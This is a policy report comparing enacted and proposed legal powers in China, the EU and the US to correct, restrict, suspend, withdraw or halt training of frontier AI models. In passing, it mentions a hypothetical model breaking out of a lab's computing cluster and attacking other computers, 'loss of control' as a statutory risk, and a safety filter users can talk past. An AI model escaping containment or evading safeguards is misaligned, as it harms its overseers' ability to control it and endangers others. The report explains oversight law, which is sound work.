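# Powers to correct, restrict and withdraw frontier AI models in enacted and proposed laws

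## Kinds of order and the questions to ask of each law

Some laws on artificial intelligence let an official or a court order a model's developer, depending on the law, to fix a fault, limit who may use the model, suspend it, take it off the market or stop training it. The models at issue here are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, which companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. China included such powers in its first rules on algorithms, the European Union has them in its AI Act, and members of the US Congress proposed several competing versions in 2026. Only enacted laws bind developers, not introduced bills or privately circulated drafts.

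### From training run to public service

Developers build a frontier model in stages. The first stage, pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026. The chips process an enormous amount of text, images and other data, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, when the model makes mistakes. Post-training then refines the model with more selective data and rewards for good answers. The resulting weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model. Running a trained model is called inference.

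Deployment means making the model available to people outside the developer. If the developer does this through a website or a programming interface, the weights stay on computers it controls, and it can cut off a user at any time. If it publishes the weights for anyone to download, it can then cut off very little access. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a study of how companies can restrict a model already in use, excludes openly released models for this reason, calling restrictions on them "largely unenforceable".

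Internal use, in which the developer's own staff and software work with the model, comes before deployment and sometimes replaces it. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public (Pistillo, *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, 2025). In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Charlotte Stix and colleagues expect the most advanced future systems to be used first inside the companies that develop them, for example to help design and train the next model.

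A legal power that applies only to models on the market may not reach a model before its release. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission seek a model's withdrawal, but Article 3 defines "making available on the market" as supply for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. The same article's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models in research, development or prototyping before market release. Pistillo sets out arguments for and against reading the Act to cover internal use and treats the question as open. American drafters have tended to name the stages separately. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. The bill's emergency power therefore lists development and internal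 use as well as deployment, as the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Lori Trahan's office shows.

### The orders, from mildest to strongest

The examples in this table are invented.

| Kind of order | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Written finding | Records an official's conclusion about the model and changes nothing by itself | An agency concludes in writing that a model gives usable help with making a nerve agent. |
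| Corrective order | Requires the developer to fix a stated fault while the activity continues | The developer has 30 days to repair a safety filter that users can talk their way past. |
| Restriction | Limits who may use the model, for what, or with which safeguards | The developer may serve vetted laboratories but must close the model to the general public. |
| Suspension | Stops an activity for a time or until the developer meets conditions | The service goes offline until an outside tester confirms the repair. |
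| Withdrawal | Stops further supply | The developer may not offer the model to any new customer. |
| Recall | Reaches copies or access already supplied | The developer must also end existing customers' access and have its business partners delete their copies of the weights. |
| Halt to training | Stops the making of a model | The developer must stop a training run halfway through. |

Restrictions are the most varied kind of order. O'Brien and colleagues listed options for developers that range from blocking individual users, through hourly caps on requests and filters on dangerous outputs, to switching off a model's access to web browsing and other tools. They also distinguished between the different acts that "shutdown" can mean. Pulling a model from the market leaves the weights intact and the developer free to use them. Powering off the computers that host it stops that use too, at least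 for a while, and decommissioning can mean destroying the weights. A law that authorises a "shutdown" without further definition leaves room to argue over which of these acts it covers. The list was written for companies, but its vocabulary has since appeared in a US House bill. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, calls for officials to consider a "graduated deployment-corrections framework".

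The terms withdrawal and recall come from product safety law, which covers goods such as toasters and cars, and they fit AI models imperfectly. Article 3 defines withdrawal as a measure to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as a measure to get a supplied system returned, taken out of service or disabled. Both definitions concern AI systems, the finished products that developers build around a model, as OpenAI built ChatGPT around its GPT models. Article 93, which gives the Commission its power, applies the two terms to models, but Article 3 doesn't define them separately for models. Withdrawal and recall differ little when customers reach a model only over the internet, because the developer can end everyone's access from its own side, but they differ greatly once customers hold the weights.

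The ranking is also rough because stopping a training run interferes most with a developer's business but takes no service away from the public, while suspending a widely used model can itself cause harm. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a full shutdown could break applications that other firms had built on the model, which in some industries could lead to deaths. They recommended fallback systems for customers whose work is safety-critical.

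Any of these measures can also be issued as an emergency order, which takes effect immediately, before a full hearing, because officials think harm is imminent. "Emergency" describes the order's timing, not its severity. An emergency restriction on one feature, for example, is milder than an ordinary recall.

### Duties, orders, injunctions and fines

A developer's duty to be able to shut a model down is different from an official's power to order the shutdown. The Kill Switch bill contains both. Subsection (b) would make large AI companies keep the technical means to stop inference, cut off users and shut the model down, and subsection (c) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to use those means after a serious incident. A law that contains only the duty leaves the decision to the company unless a court intervenes. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom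 vetoed in 2024, took roughly that form. If a law contains only the power, an official may order a shutdown that the company has never rehearsed and cannot carry out quickly.

It also matters whether an agency can issue the order itself or must sue for an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. The Kill Switch bill allows court action as well, since the Secretary may refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can bring a civil action in a federal district court. Once an agency has issued an order, the company normally has to obey while it seeks relief, and under the Kill Switch bill a petition for reconsideration does not pause the order. When the government seeks an injunction, the model normally keeps running until a judge is persuaded, though courts can grant temporary orders quickly when harm looks close. Because an agency can act faster on its own,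 including when it is mistaken, the developer's rights of challenge matter more where a law lets the agency issue the order.

Finally, a fine penalizes past conduct. It may deter violations, but a company can pay it and leave the model online. An order governs future conduct, and it can apply even if no one has broken a rule. A developer could meet every obligation in a statute and still find that its model helps people build weapons. A law can also combine the two by penalizing a company that disobeys an order. Under the Kill Switch bill, defying an emergency order could carry a penalty of up to $20 million a day, ten times the daily maximum for the bill's other violations.

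### What to ask of each law

Seven questions bring out most of the differences between one law and another.

- Who decides? It may be a minister, a specialised agency or a judge, and some laws make one official consult others first.
- What must the decision-maker find, and on what evidence? The Kill Switch bill requires a determination that an incident has occurred. Trahan's office describes a power in the FRONTIER Act that rests on imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could act before any harm. "Catastrophic risk" is itself a statutory category, with thresholds of deaths or damage that vary by law. "Loss of control", broadly a model acting outside its developer's or operator's control, varies as well.
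- Which activity can the order reach: training, internal use, deployment, or copies already in other hands?
- Does the developer get a hearing before the order takes effect, or only afterwards?
- How long does the order last? Some orders expire on a fixed date unless officials renew them. Others run until the developer meets stated conditions, which gives the official who judges those conditions a second power.
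- What is the penalty for disobeying?
- Who can review the order, and does it stay in force during the review?

American states also legislate on AI, so a further question is whether a federal law would preempt, or displace, state law. A federal bill can create a new power and also stop states from imposing their own requirements. According to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act includes a clause that would bar states from adding new obligations on developers in areas such as catastrophic-risk transparency and incident reporting.

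### Why the laws count computing operations

Each law also needs a rule for which models it covers, usually a threshold of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Article 51 of the EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which puts it in the Act's strictest category of general-purpose models. US texts usually set the threshold at 10^26.

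According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, reaching 10^26 operations would take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or 20,000 chips running for half a year. The paper estimates that the computing for a final training run would cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, on what it calls rather optimistic assumptions about rental prices.

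The case for using training compute as the measure is mostly practical. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, which can do more damage through misuse or failure. Compute is a single number that a developer can calculate easily, and the company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model's design. Because compute rises with cost, a high threshold spares universities and small firms. A developer can also estimate compute before training starts, which is important for any power to halt training because nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet.

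Heim and Koessler also made clear that compute is a crude proxy for danger. Compute correlates with a model's prediction error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. They concluded that a compute threshold should serve as a first filter to pick out models for notification and testing, and that the test results should generally determine what a developer must do about a risk. On that reasoning, crossing 10^26 operations should never be enough to justify suspending a model, so the official needs a separate finding about the model itself.

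Training compute has become a weaker proxy for capability because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a capability that would need 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that samples many answers or reasons at length. The second model would fall below both the European and the American thresholds. The paper also compares the EU Act with a US executive order (since revoked) and the UK's voluntary code, and finds that none of them attaches any obligation to computing at the time of use.

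Drafters can partly fix this by counting the computing used in more of the training. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only pre-training, because fine-tuning typically added around 1% to the total and developers repeat it constantly. The EU Act's recitals and the FRONTIER bill also count later training. Neither approach counts computing used after release, where Ansari sees the gap.

The number of models above the thresholds keeps growing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations. The first model it estimated to exceed 10^26 was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and it projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Bertuzzi (April 2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission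 to update its threshold, but that it had not committed to doing so.

It is not obvious whether updates should lower or raise a compute threshold. More efficient training methods put a given capability within reach of less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But a growing number of models exceed the threshold, and raising it would exclude some that are perhaps harmless. Article 51 lets the Commission amend its threshold to keep up with the state of the art. The FRONTIER bill would let a Commerce Department official only raise the threshold, so if a dangerous model appeared below 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it. The Kill Switch bill would instead cover systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at market prices. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years for machine-learning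 chips. If that continues, the bill's threshold, measured in operations, would double at the same rate unless officials used their power to revise it.

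## China's orders to correct, suspend and remove AI services

China's AI rules apply to services that companies offer to the public, with no compute threshold. The strictest duties fall on services with "public opinion properties" or a capacity for "social mobilization", meaning roughly that they could spread opinions widely or move people to act together. A chatbot much less capable than a frontier model can therefore face the same orders. Most of the orders don't apply to a frontier model that its developer doesn't offer to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, coordinates enforcement, and its local offices carry out much of it. Officials can issue the orders without asking a court first.

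*中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a survey by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026), describes these rules as departmental regulations under three general statutes, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. The regulations define what an AI provider must do, and officials use the statutes to impose the heaviest penalties.

### Freezing a service's updates

The earliest of the regulations took effect on 1 March 2022 and covers algorithms that select, rank or generate what people see online. According to DigiChina's translation, *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), the CAC and the telecommunications, police and market regulators may assess an algorithm's security, point out problems and set a deadline for fixing them. If a company breaches certain duties, regulators warn or publicly criticize it and order it to correct the breach by a deadline. If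 it refuses, or if the circumstances are grave, they order a provisional suspension of "information updates" and fine it 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000).

One of those duties, in Article 8, forbids algorithmic models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending, so a corrective order could already cover a model's design in 2022. The suspension of updates was written with feeds in mind. A news or video app becomes outdated if it can't post anything new. It is unclear what suspending updates would mean for a chatbot, which writes something new in every answer.

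The rules on "deep synthesis" followed on 10 January 2023. China uses this term for AI-generated or AI-altered text, voices, images and video. In AGORA's English text of the *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022), Article 21 lets officials "request" that a company suspend information updates, new user registrations or "other related services", but the next sentence obliges the company to take the measures and remove the threat.

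This power is broader than the one from 2022. Officials can use it when they find that a service has "larger information security risks", even if no one has broken a rule. They can also direct the order at "technical supporters", the companies that supply the technology behind someone else's service, such as a developer whose model runs inside another firm's app. Article 13 also requires app stores to check whether a service has completed its security assessment and filing, and to refuse, suspend or remove services that break the rules.

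### The April 2023 draft and the final Interim Measures

The CAC published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. Three months later, it and six other agencies issued a gentler final version, the Interim Measures, in force since 15 August 2023. The table compares DigiChina's translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), with AGORA's translation of the final text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

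| Point | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, in force August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and internal use | Covers "research, development, and use" of generative products | Excludes both unless the organisation serves the mainland public |
| Unlawful output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't recur | Stop it promptly, correct the model by further training or similar means, and report it |
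| Security assessment | Submit one to the CAC before offering the service to the public | Carry one out if the service could shape opinion or mobilise people; no stated deadline |
| Refusal to correct, or a serious case | Suspension or termination of the service, plus a fine of 10,000–100,000 yuan | Suspension of the service |

The draft's scope was less certain than the English suggests, because the Chinese sentence can also mean developing or using generative products in order to serve the public, which would leave out pure research. The final text made that exclusion explicit. According to *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), a law firm's commentary, the change greatly reduced the burden on companies still developing a model and reassured firms that wanted to use generative AI in their own offices.

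For a frontier developer, this exclusion is the most important limit in the Interim Measures. A company can train a model and use it internally without being covered by them. Once it offers a service to the public, including through a programming interface, it becomes a "provider", and the Measures also cover how it trained the model. Article 7 requires providers to use lawfully sourced data and foundation models in pre-training and later training, and to get consent for personal information. Under Article 19, inspectors can make a provider explain where its training data came from, how its staff labelled the data and how its algorithms work. The inspectors must keep trade secrets confidential.

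Article 14 requires the provider to respond first. When it discovers illegal content, it must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through retraining and tell the authorities. If a user is breaking the law with the service, the provider must warn them, limit the functions they can use or end their service, and must report this as well. Retraining is the only change to the model itself that the Measures require, and unlike a halt order, it involves more training. Dropping the draft's three-month deadline made the duty more realistic, since no developer can promise that further training will remove a given kind of answer by a fixed date, but it also made a breach harder to establish.

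If a provider breaches the Measures, Article 21 requires officials to apply any penalty set by the general statutes. If those statutes set no penalty, officials use the Measures' own sequence, which begins with a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem within a set period. They order suspension of the related services if the provider refuses to make corrections or if the circumstances are serious. The article sets no maximum length for a suspension and no conditions for lifting it, and it doesn't mention recalling copies of a model or deleting weights.

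PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) describes the removal of fines and termination as a preference for guiding companies towards correction first. The Measures do follow that order, but authorities can still fine or close a provider under the statutes.

The grounds for an order mostly concern content. Article 4 prohibits output that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene or false. It also sets duties to prevent discrimination and to respect intellectual property and personal rights. It does not mention dangerous capabilities or loss of control. Officials could probably use the items on national security or people's physical well-being against a model that helps with weapons, but they would be stretching rules written for other purposes.

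If a service from outside mainland China breaks the rules, Article 20 has the CAC notify "relevant organs" to take technical and other necessary measures against it, which in practice most likely means blocking it. The foreign developer receives no order to fix or withdraw anything, and its model stays available elsewhere.

### Filing as a gate to release

Providers of services that could shape opinion or mobilise people must also file their algorithms with the CAC under the 2022 provisions. The procedure resembles a notification, since a company files within 10 working days after it starts the service. It reports its name, the type of algorithm, the field of application and a self-assessment. The authorities then have 30 working days to accept the filing and publish a number, or to reject it as incomplete and explain why. They can cancel a filing obtained with false materials.

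Enforcement has made filing work more like a permit. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses of AI applications, and failure to file or register large models was first on its list of targets. Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026), which carries the regulator's account, reports that Huawei added a special check of generative AI filings to its app store. A company that can't show a filing may therefore lose its main way of reaching phone users without receiving a suspension order.

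The CAC announced on 17 March 2026 that 48 generative AI services had completed filing and 46 applications or functions had completed registration in January and February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that the capital had more than 200 registered models in January, about 30 percent of the national total, which implies nearly 700 nationwide.

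Because companies must file before launch, the Chinese authorities can hold back a service by finding its paperwork incomplete, without having to prove harm. Regulators that can act only after release don't have this advantage. But the filing requirement doesn't apply until a company tries to launch a service, so the authorities can't use it to control training runs or internal use.

### Closures and licence revocation under the Cybersecurity Law

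The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed the Cybersecurity Law in 2016 and amended it on 28 October 2025, effective 1 January 2026. A new Article 20 commits the state to support AI research and computing infrastructure, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and security supervision, but it creates no orders or penalties. The powers that matter to AI companies are in the general provisions of the law, which CSET's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026) translates in full.

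Articles 52 and 69 fit chatbots best. Under Article 52, officials who find prohibited information online must require the network operator to stop transmitting it, delete it and keep records. Article 69 sets the consequences for operators that don't comply. It also applies to operators that fail to remove prohibited material published by their users, but a chatbot's answers don't fit easily into that category.

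| Finding under Article 69 | Fine on the company (yuan) | Fine on responsible individuals (yuan) | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to stop or delete prohibited information | 50,000–500,000, at officials' discretion | None | Correction, with a warning and public criticism |
| Refusal to correct, or serious circumstances | 500,000–2 million | 50,000–200,000 | Officials may also suspend the business, close the website or app, or revoke permits or the operating licence |
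| Exceptionally severe impact or consequences | 2 million–10 million | 200,000–1 million | The same orders, no longer optional |

The law firm Linklaters lists the power to shut down apps among the amendments' changes. It also notes that authorities can now penalise various violations as soon as they discover them, whereas before they had to wait until a company refused to correct them. The maximum fine, about $1.5 million, is small for a company like Alibaba or ByteDance, which would lose far more if authorities closed one of its apps or revoked its operating licence.

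The law is milder on technical faults. Under Article 62, a provider that leaves a security defect in its product, or fails to report it, faces a correction order, a warning and fines, which reach 10 million yuan in cases such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. Neither Article 62 nor Article 61, which covers failures to protect a network, lists suspension, closure or licence revocation. Officials would therefore need another legal basis to close an app over a dangerous security flaw, although Article 69 lets them close one that keeps transmitting forbidden content. Article 21 of the deep synthesis rules, which applies to "larger information security risks", could provide that basis.

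Article 60 allows temporary restrictions on network communications in particular regions, with State Council approval, to protect national security or deal with a major public security incident. This is the closest the law comes to an emergency order, but it applies to networks rather than models. Article 77 also lets the authorities freeze the assets of foreign organisations whose activities seriously damage China's cybersecurity.

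### Summonses and means of challenge

Chinese regulators often start by summoning a company to a meeting. Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law authorises provincial or higher authorities to call in a network operator's legal representative or head when they discover a "relatively significant" security risk or when an incident has occurred. The operator must then make the changes the authorities require. Regulators can therefore impose binding corrections without finding that the company broke the law or issuing a formal penalty.

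Article 58 may also cover activity that the Interim Measures exclude. The Cybersecurity Law applies to anyone who builds, runs or uses a network in mainland China, and its definition of a network includes any system of computers that stores and processes information. A laboratory's internal computing cluster fits that definition. If a model being tested there broke out and attacked other computers, officials could treat this as a security incident, summon the laboratory's head and demand changes, even if the public had never used the model. This is an inference from the text, and the regulator's published results for 2026 include no such case.

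Neither the Interim Measures nor the Cybersecurity Law contains its own procedure for appealing an order. The right to complain in Article 18 of the Interim Measures belongs to users. In the Cybersecurity Law, Article 73 refers to the general Law on Administrative Penalties for grounds to reduce or waive a penalty, and Article 74 provides for discipline against officials who abuse their power. A company that wanted to contest a suspension would have to rely on general administrative law, and nothing in the AI rules pauses the order while it does so.

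At least one dispute has reached a higher court, but it was a criminal case. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's January bulletin, lists an appeal hearing in what it calls China's first case of AI service providers receiving criminal sentences over pornographic content.

### Rules on human-like AI services

The newest rules that directly affect the large chatbots concern AI companions. Five agencies led by the CAC issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. Article 2, in City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), covers services to the mainland public that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to sustain an emotional interaction. The rules do not cover customer service bots or workplace assistants.

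Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists content requirements, safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and elderly users. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, providers must also detect emotional distress and intervene in a crisis, and may not train models on sensitive personal data from users' conversations. IAPP puts the fines at up to 100,000 yuan for simple violations and up to 200,000 yuan if people are harmed.

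*AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules as the first to treat emotional inducement by human-like AI as the core risk. It connects them with new measures on ethics review of AI, which ten agencies issued that spring, and with draft rules on digital humans.

Companies began removing features before they could be fined. ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would close the customised agents on Doubao and Qwen, two of China's most prominent chatbots, on 15 July, the day the rules took effect. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that ByteDance cited "product adjustment" and gave users until 15 October to export their conversations before it deleted them. An industry observer interviewed for the article suggested that the motives were compliance, preventing misuse, and cutting spending on a product with little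 commercial future. Tencent had already removed a similar feature in June, and users who lost their chat histories protested, according to China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026).

None of these accounts mentions an official order, and the companies acted on their own initiative, at least formally. As in a product recall, they withdrew a function and later cut off what users already had. The underlying models stayed in service.

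### Enforcement in 2026

Several of the year's cases arose from missing labels on AI-generated content. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* (2026) records that on 12 February the CAC concluded investigations into platforms that had spread unlabelled AI material. In late April regulators punished three more platforms. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) lists regulatory inquiries (probably summonses), correction orders, warnings, and penalties for the individuals responsible, but does not mention a suspension.

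The national campaign was much larger. In its first phase, from April to early July, the CAC and its local offices targeted missing filings, weak safety filters, missing labels and "data poisoning", which means planting manipulated material in the data that models learn from. Xinhua reported that they "dealt with" more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products and 26,000 accounts, deleted over 6 million items of information, and took down some 1,300 AI goods on sale and nine open-source datasets. The Chinese verb for "dealt with" can mean anything from a correction to a closure, and the regulator gave no breakdown, so the total doesn't show how many products were suspended.

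Local offices used different methods. Beijing's office took down a batch of AI apps and the accounts that ran them. Guangdong's combined technical patrols with on-site supervision and summonses. In Zhejiang, where Alibaba is based, the office had companies improve semantic judgement and run frequent regression tests (re-running old tests after each change to catch faults that return). It also looked at the safety of training data. Zhejiang's measures come closest of those published to an order about a model itself, but the report names no company and does not describe any model that had to stop operating.

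The second phase focused more on content. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported on 2 September that authorities had removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. The targets were false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation of real people and harm to minors. The published examples include accounts that used face- and voice-swapping tools to pose as public figures, and platforms whose AI agents produced sexually explicit dialogue. App stores run by Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo tightened their vetting and rechecked apps they already carried.

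Some cases have concerned user data. In *促进人工智能健康发展 新修改的网络安全法本月起施行*, the journalist 金 (2026) described a Beijing company's app that recorded which other apps people installed and deleted, even when they weren't using it. It also demanded unnecessary access to phone storage when they uploaded AI avatars. The police have also acted against users. In November the Ministry of Public Security publicised ten cases of AI-made rumours, and Global Times' *China's MPS details 10 cases of AI-generated online rumors* (2026) reports that a man named Ma faces criminal measures over a fake video of a glass bridge collapsing.

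The campaign results mention the leading laboratories only for their own controls. DeepSeek screens its training data for manipulated samples, Zhipu checks long conversations for users who change their intent midway, and MiniMax blocks attempts to write viruses and phishing software. According to the September report, Doubao, Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao and Baidu's Ernie Bot now review training data and output more strictly. The regulator may have privately pressed the companies to adopt these controls, as Chinese regulators can through summonses. Neither campaign report records an order to suspend one of these companies' models or to stop a training run, and neither cites a model's dangerous capabilities as the reason for an order. The nine datasets are the only training material that the regulator counts as removed.

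## The EU AI Act's powers over general-purpose models

The European Commission has had powers under the AI Act to act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. By then, Italy had used data protection law to restrict two chatbots.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It relied on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets a national authority impose a temporary or permanent limit on the processing of personal data, including a ban. A chatbot can't answer people without processing what they type, so the order effectively suspended the service.

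The Garante objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT gave false information about people and that OpenAI did not check users' ages. The authority's president signed the order as an urgent measure, and it took effect before OpenAI could respond. OpenAI then blocked access from Italy.

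On 11 April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order, most of them due by 30 April. OpenAI had to publish a fuller privacy notice, let people object to the use of their data for training, and ask users to confirm their age. None of the conditions required it to retrain the model. OpenAI made changes and restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after the block, while the Garante continued its investigation.

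On 28 January 2025 the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the DeepSeek chatbot what personal data they collected and whether they trained models on it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. Two days later the Garante used the same GDPR power to order an immediate limit on processing Italian users' data. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but anyone could still download the weights of DeepSeek's R1 model.

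Neither company had an EU establishment when the Garante acted, so any national authority could proceed alone. OpenAI has since set up its European base in Ireland, so the Irish authority would now normally take the lead. The GDPR also has a narrower purpose than AI safety. If a model handled personal data lawfully but gave usable help with making a nerve agent, a data protection authority would probably have no grounds for an order against it.

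### Alerts, documents and tests

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power over providers of general-purpose models, meaning the companies that develop them and place them on the EU market. The Commission entrusts this work to its AI Office, and national authorities can only ask the Commission to act. The Act covers these providers wherever they are located (see the scope provision in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

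The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* summarises what the Act requires of providers. All providers must adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They must also document the model, unless it poses no systemic risk and they release it under a free and open-source licence with its weights public. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. "Systemic risk" means the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models or others with equivalent impact. The Commission's examples include making chemical or biological weapons easier to develop and losing control of an autonomous model. These duties began on 2 August 2025, a year before the enforcement powers, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models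 into line.

A case can start with the scientific panel, for which the European Commission recruited 60 independent experts. Under Article 90 of the Act, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It doesn't oblige the Commission to act, and the Commission can start a case without one. Companies that build products on a model can also complain to the AI Office.

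The Commission's next step is usually to request documents under Article 91, which lets it ask for the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the possible fines for wrong or misleading answers.

If the documents aren't enough to determine whether the provider has complied, Article 92 lets the AI Office test the model. It can also test a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the panel. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but doesn't need its consent. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

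The Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before making any of these requests. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission describes informal compliance talks as "a first tool of choice" and says its formal powers are for cases where talks are not enough. Limited staff may be one reason to prefer talks. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit for systemic-risk models as small and the pool of qualified outside evaluators as even smaller. It cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

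### The three measures in Article 93

Once the Commission wants a provider to change something, it turns to Article 93. The European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request a provider to do three kinds of thing:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the duties on documentation, copyright and training summaries, and the duty of non-EU providers to appoint a representative in the Union;
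- reduce a risk, if the AI Office's tests of the model have led to a "serious and substantiated concern" that it poses a systemic risk across the Union;
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

The strongest measures have the fewest written conditions. Suppose the Commission learns that a model helps novices grow a dangerous virus. Before it can request a better filter under the second item, it must evaluate the model and find grounds for serious and substantiated concern. To request the model's withdrawal, the text requires only that the measure be necessary and appropriate.

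The legislators probably didn't intend a filter to need more proof than a withdrawal, and other parts of EU law narrow that difference in proof. A withdrawal isn't "necessary" if a filter would remove the danger, and the EU's general principle of proportionality requires the Commission to choose the least burdensome measure that works. To show that no milder measure would work, the Commission would need much the same evidence that an evaluation produces. Recital 164, in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act, also presents restriction, withdrawal and recall as ways to make compliance with the obligations "enforceable", which suggests that the provider must have breached an obligation. But recitals only guide interpretation, and Article 93 doesn't mention a breach in connection with these measures.

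Under the third item, the Commission probably needs solid evidence of a breach or a danger, but that evidence can come from sources other than an evaluation, such as the developer's own incident report. The drafters did not repeat the evaluation requirement in this item. The item also covers general-purpose models outside the systemic-risk category, and a concern about systemic risk would be an odd condition for restricting those. No court has yet ruled on the question.

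The first item also has a gap, because it leaves out Article 55, which sets additional duties for models with systemic risk. If a developer protected its weights so badly that thieves could copy them, it would breach Article 55, but the Commission couldn't use the first item to request a fix. It would instead have to evaluate the model and request mitigation, request a restriction or withdrawal, or fine the company for the breach.

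None of the three items in Article 93 mentions training. A mitigation request might still affect training, because Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, but this is contestable because the Act exempts research before release. Article 93 also sets no maximum duration for a measure and no procedure for lifting it.

A provider can sometimes avoid a request by offering commitments. If the provider of a model with systemic risk proposes mitigation measures during a structured dialogue, the Commission may make them binding by decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies offer changes to end an investigation without a finding against them. The provider gets to write the first draft of its own restrictions, and the Commission gets a result sooner. However, the Act is unclear about what happens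 if the provider breaks a binding commitment. That isn't on the list of conduct the Commission can fine, so to impose a fine, the Commission would have to show that the provider also breached a duty in the Act or refused a requested measure.

### Whether a request is an order

The word "request" in Article 93 suggests that a provider may decline, and the rest of the Act gives some support to that reading. Under Article 79, on AI systems, national authorities "require" a company to act. Articles 91 and 92 use "request", but each adds that the provider "shall" supply what the Commission asked for. Article 93 contains no such sentence. The Commission, describing its own powers, refers to "requiring" risk mitigation but to "requesting" restriction, withdrawal or recall.

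The main argument that a request is binding comes from Article 101, which lets the Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently "failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93". A company that openly refuses to withdraw a model could hardly deny acting intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He also reports a lower maximum for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets the same maximum for every breach it lists.

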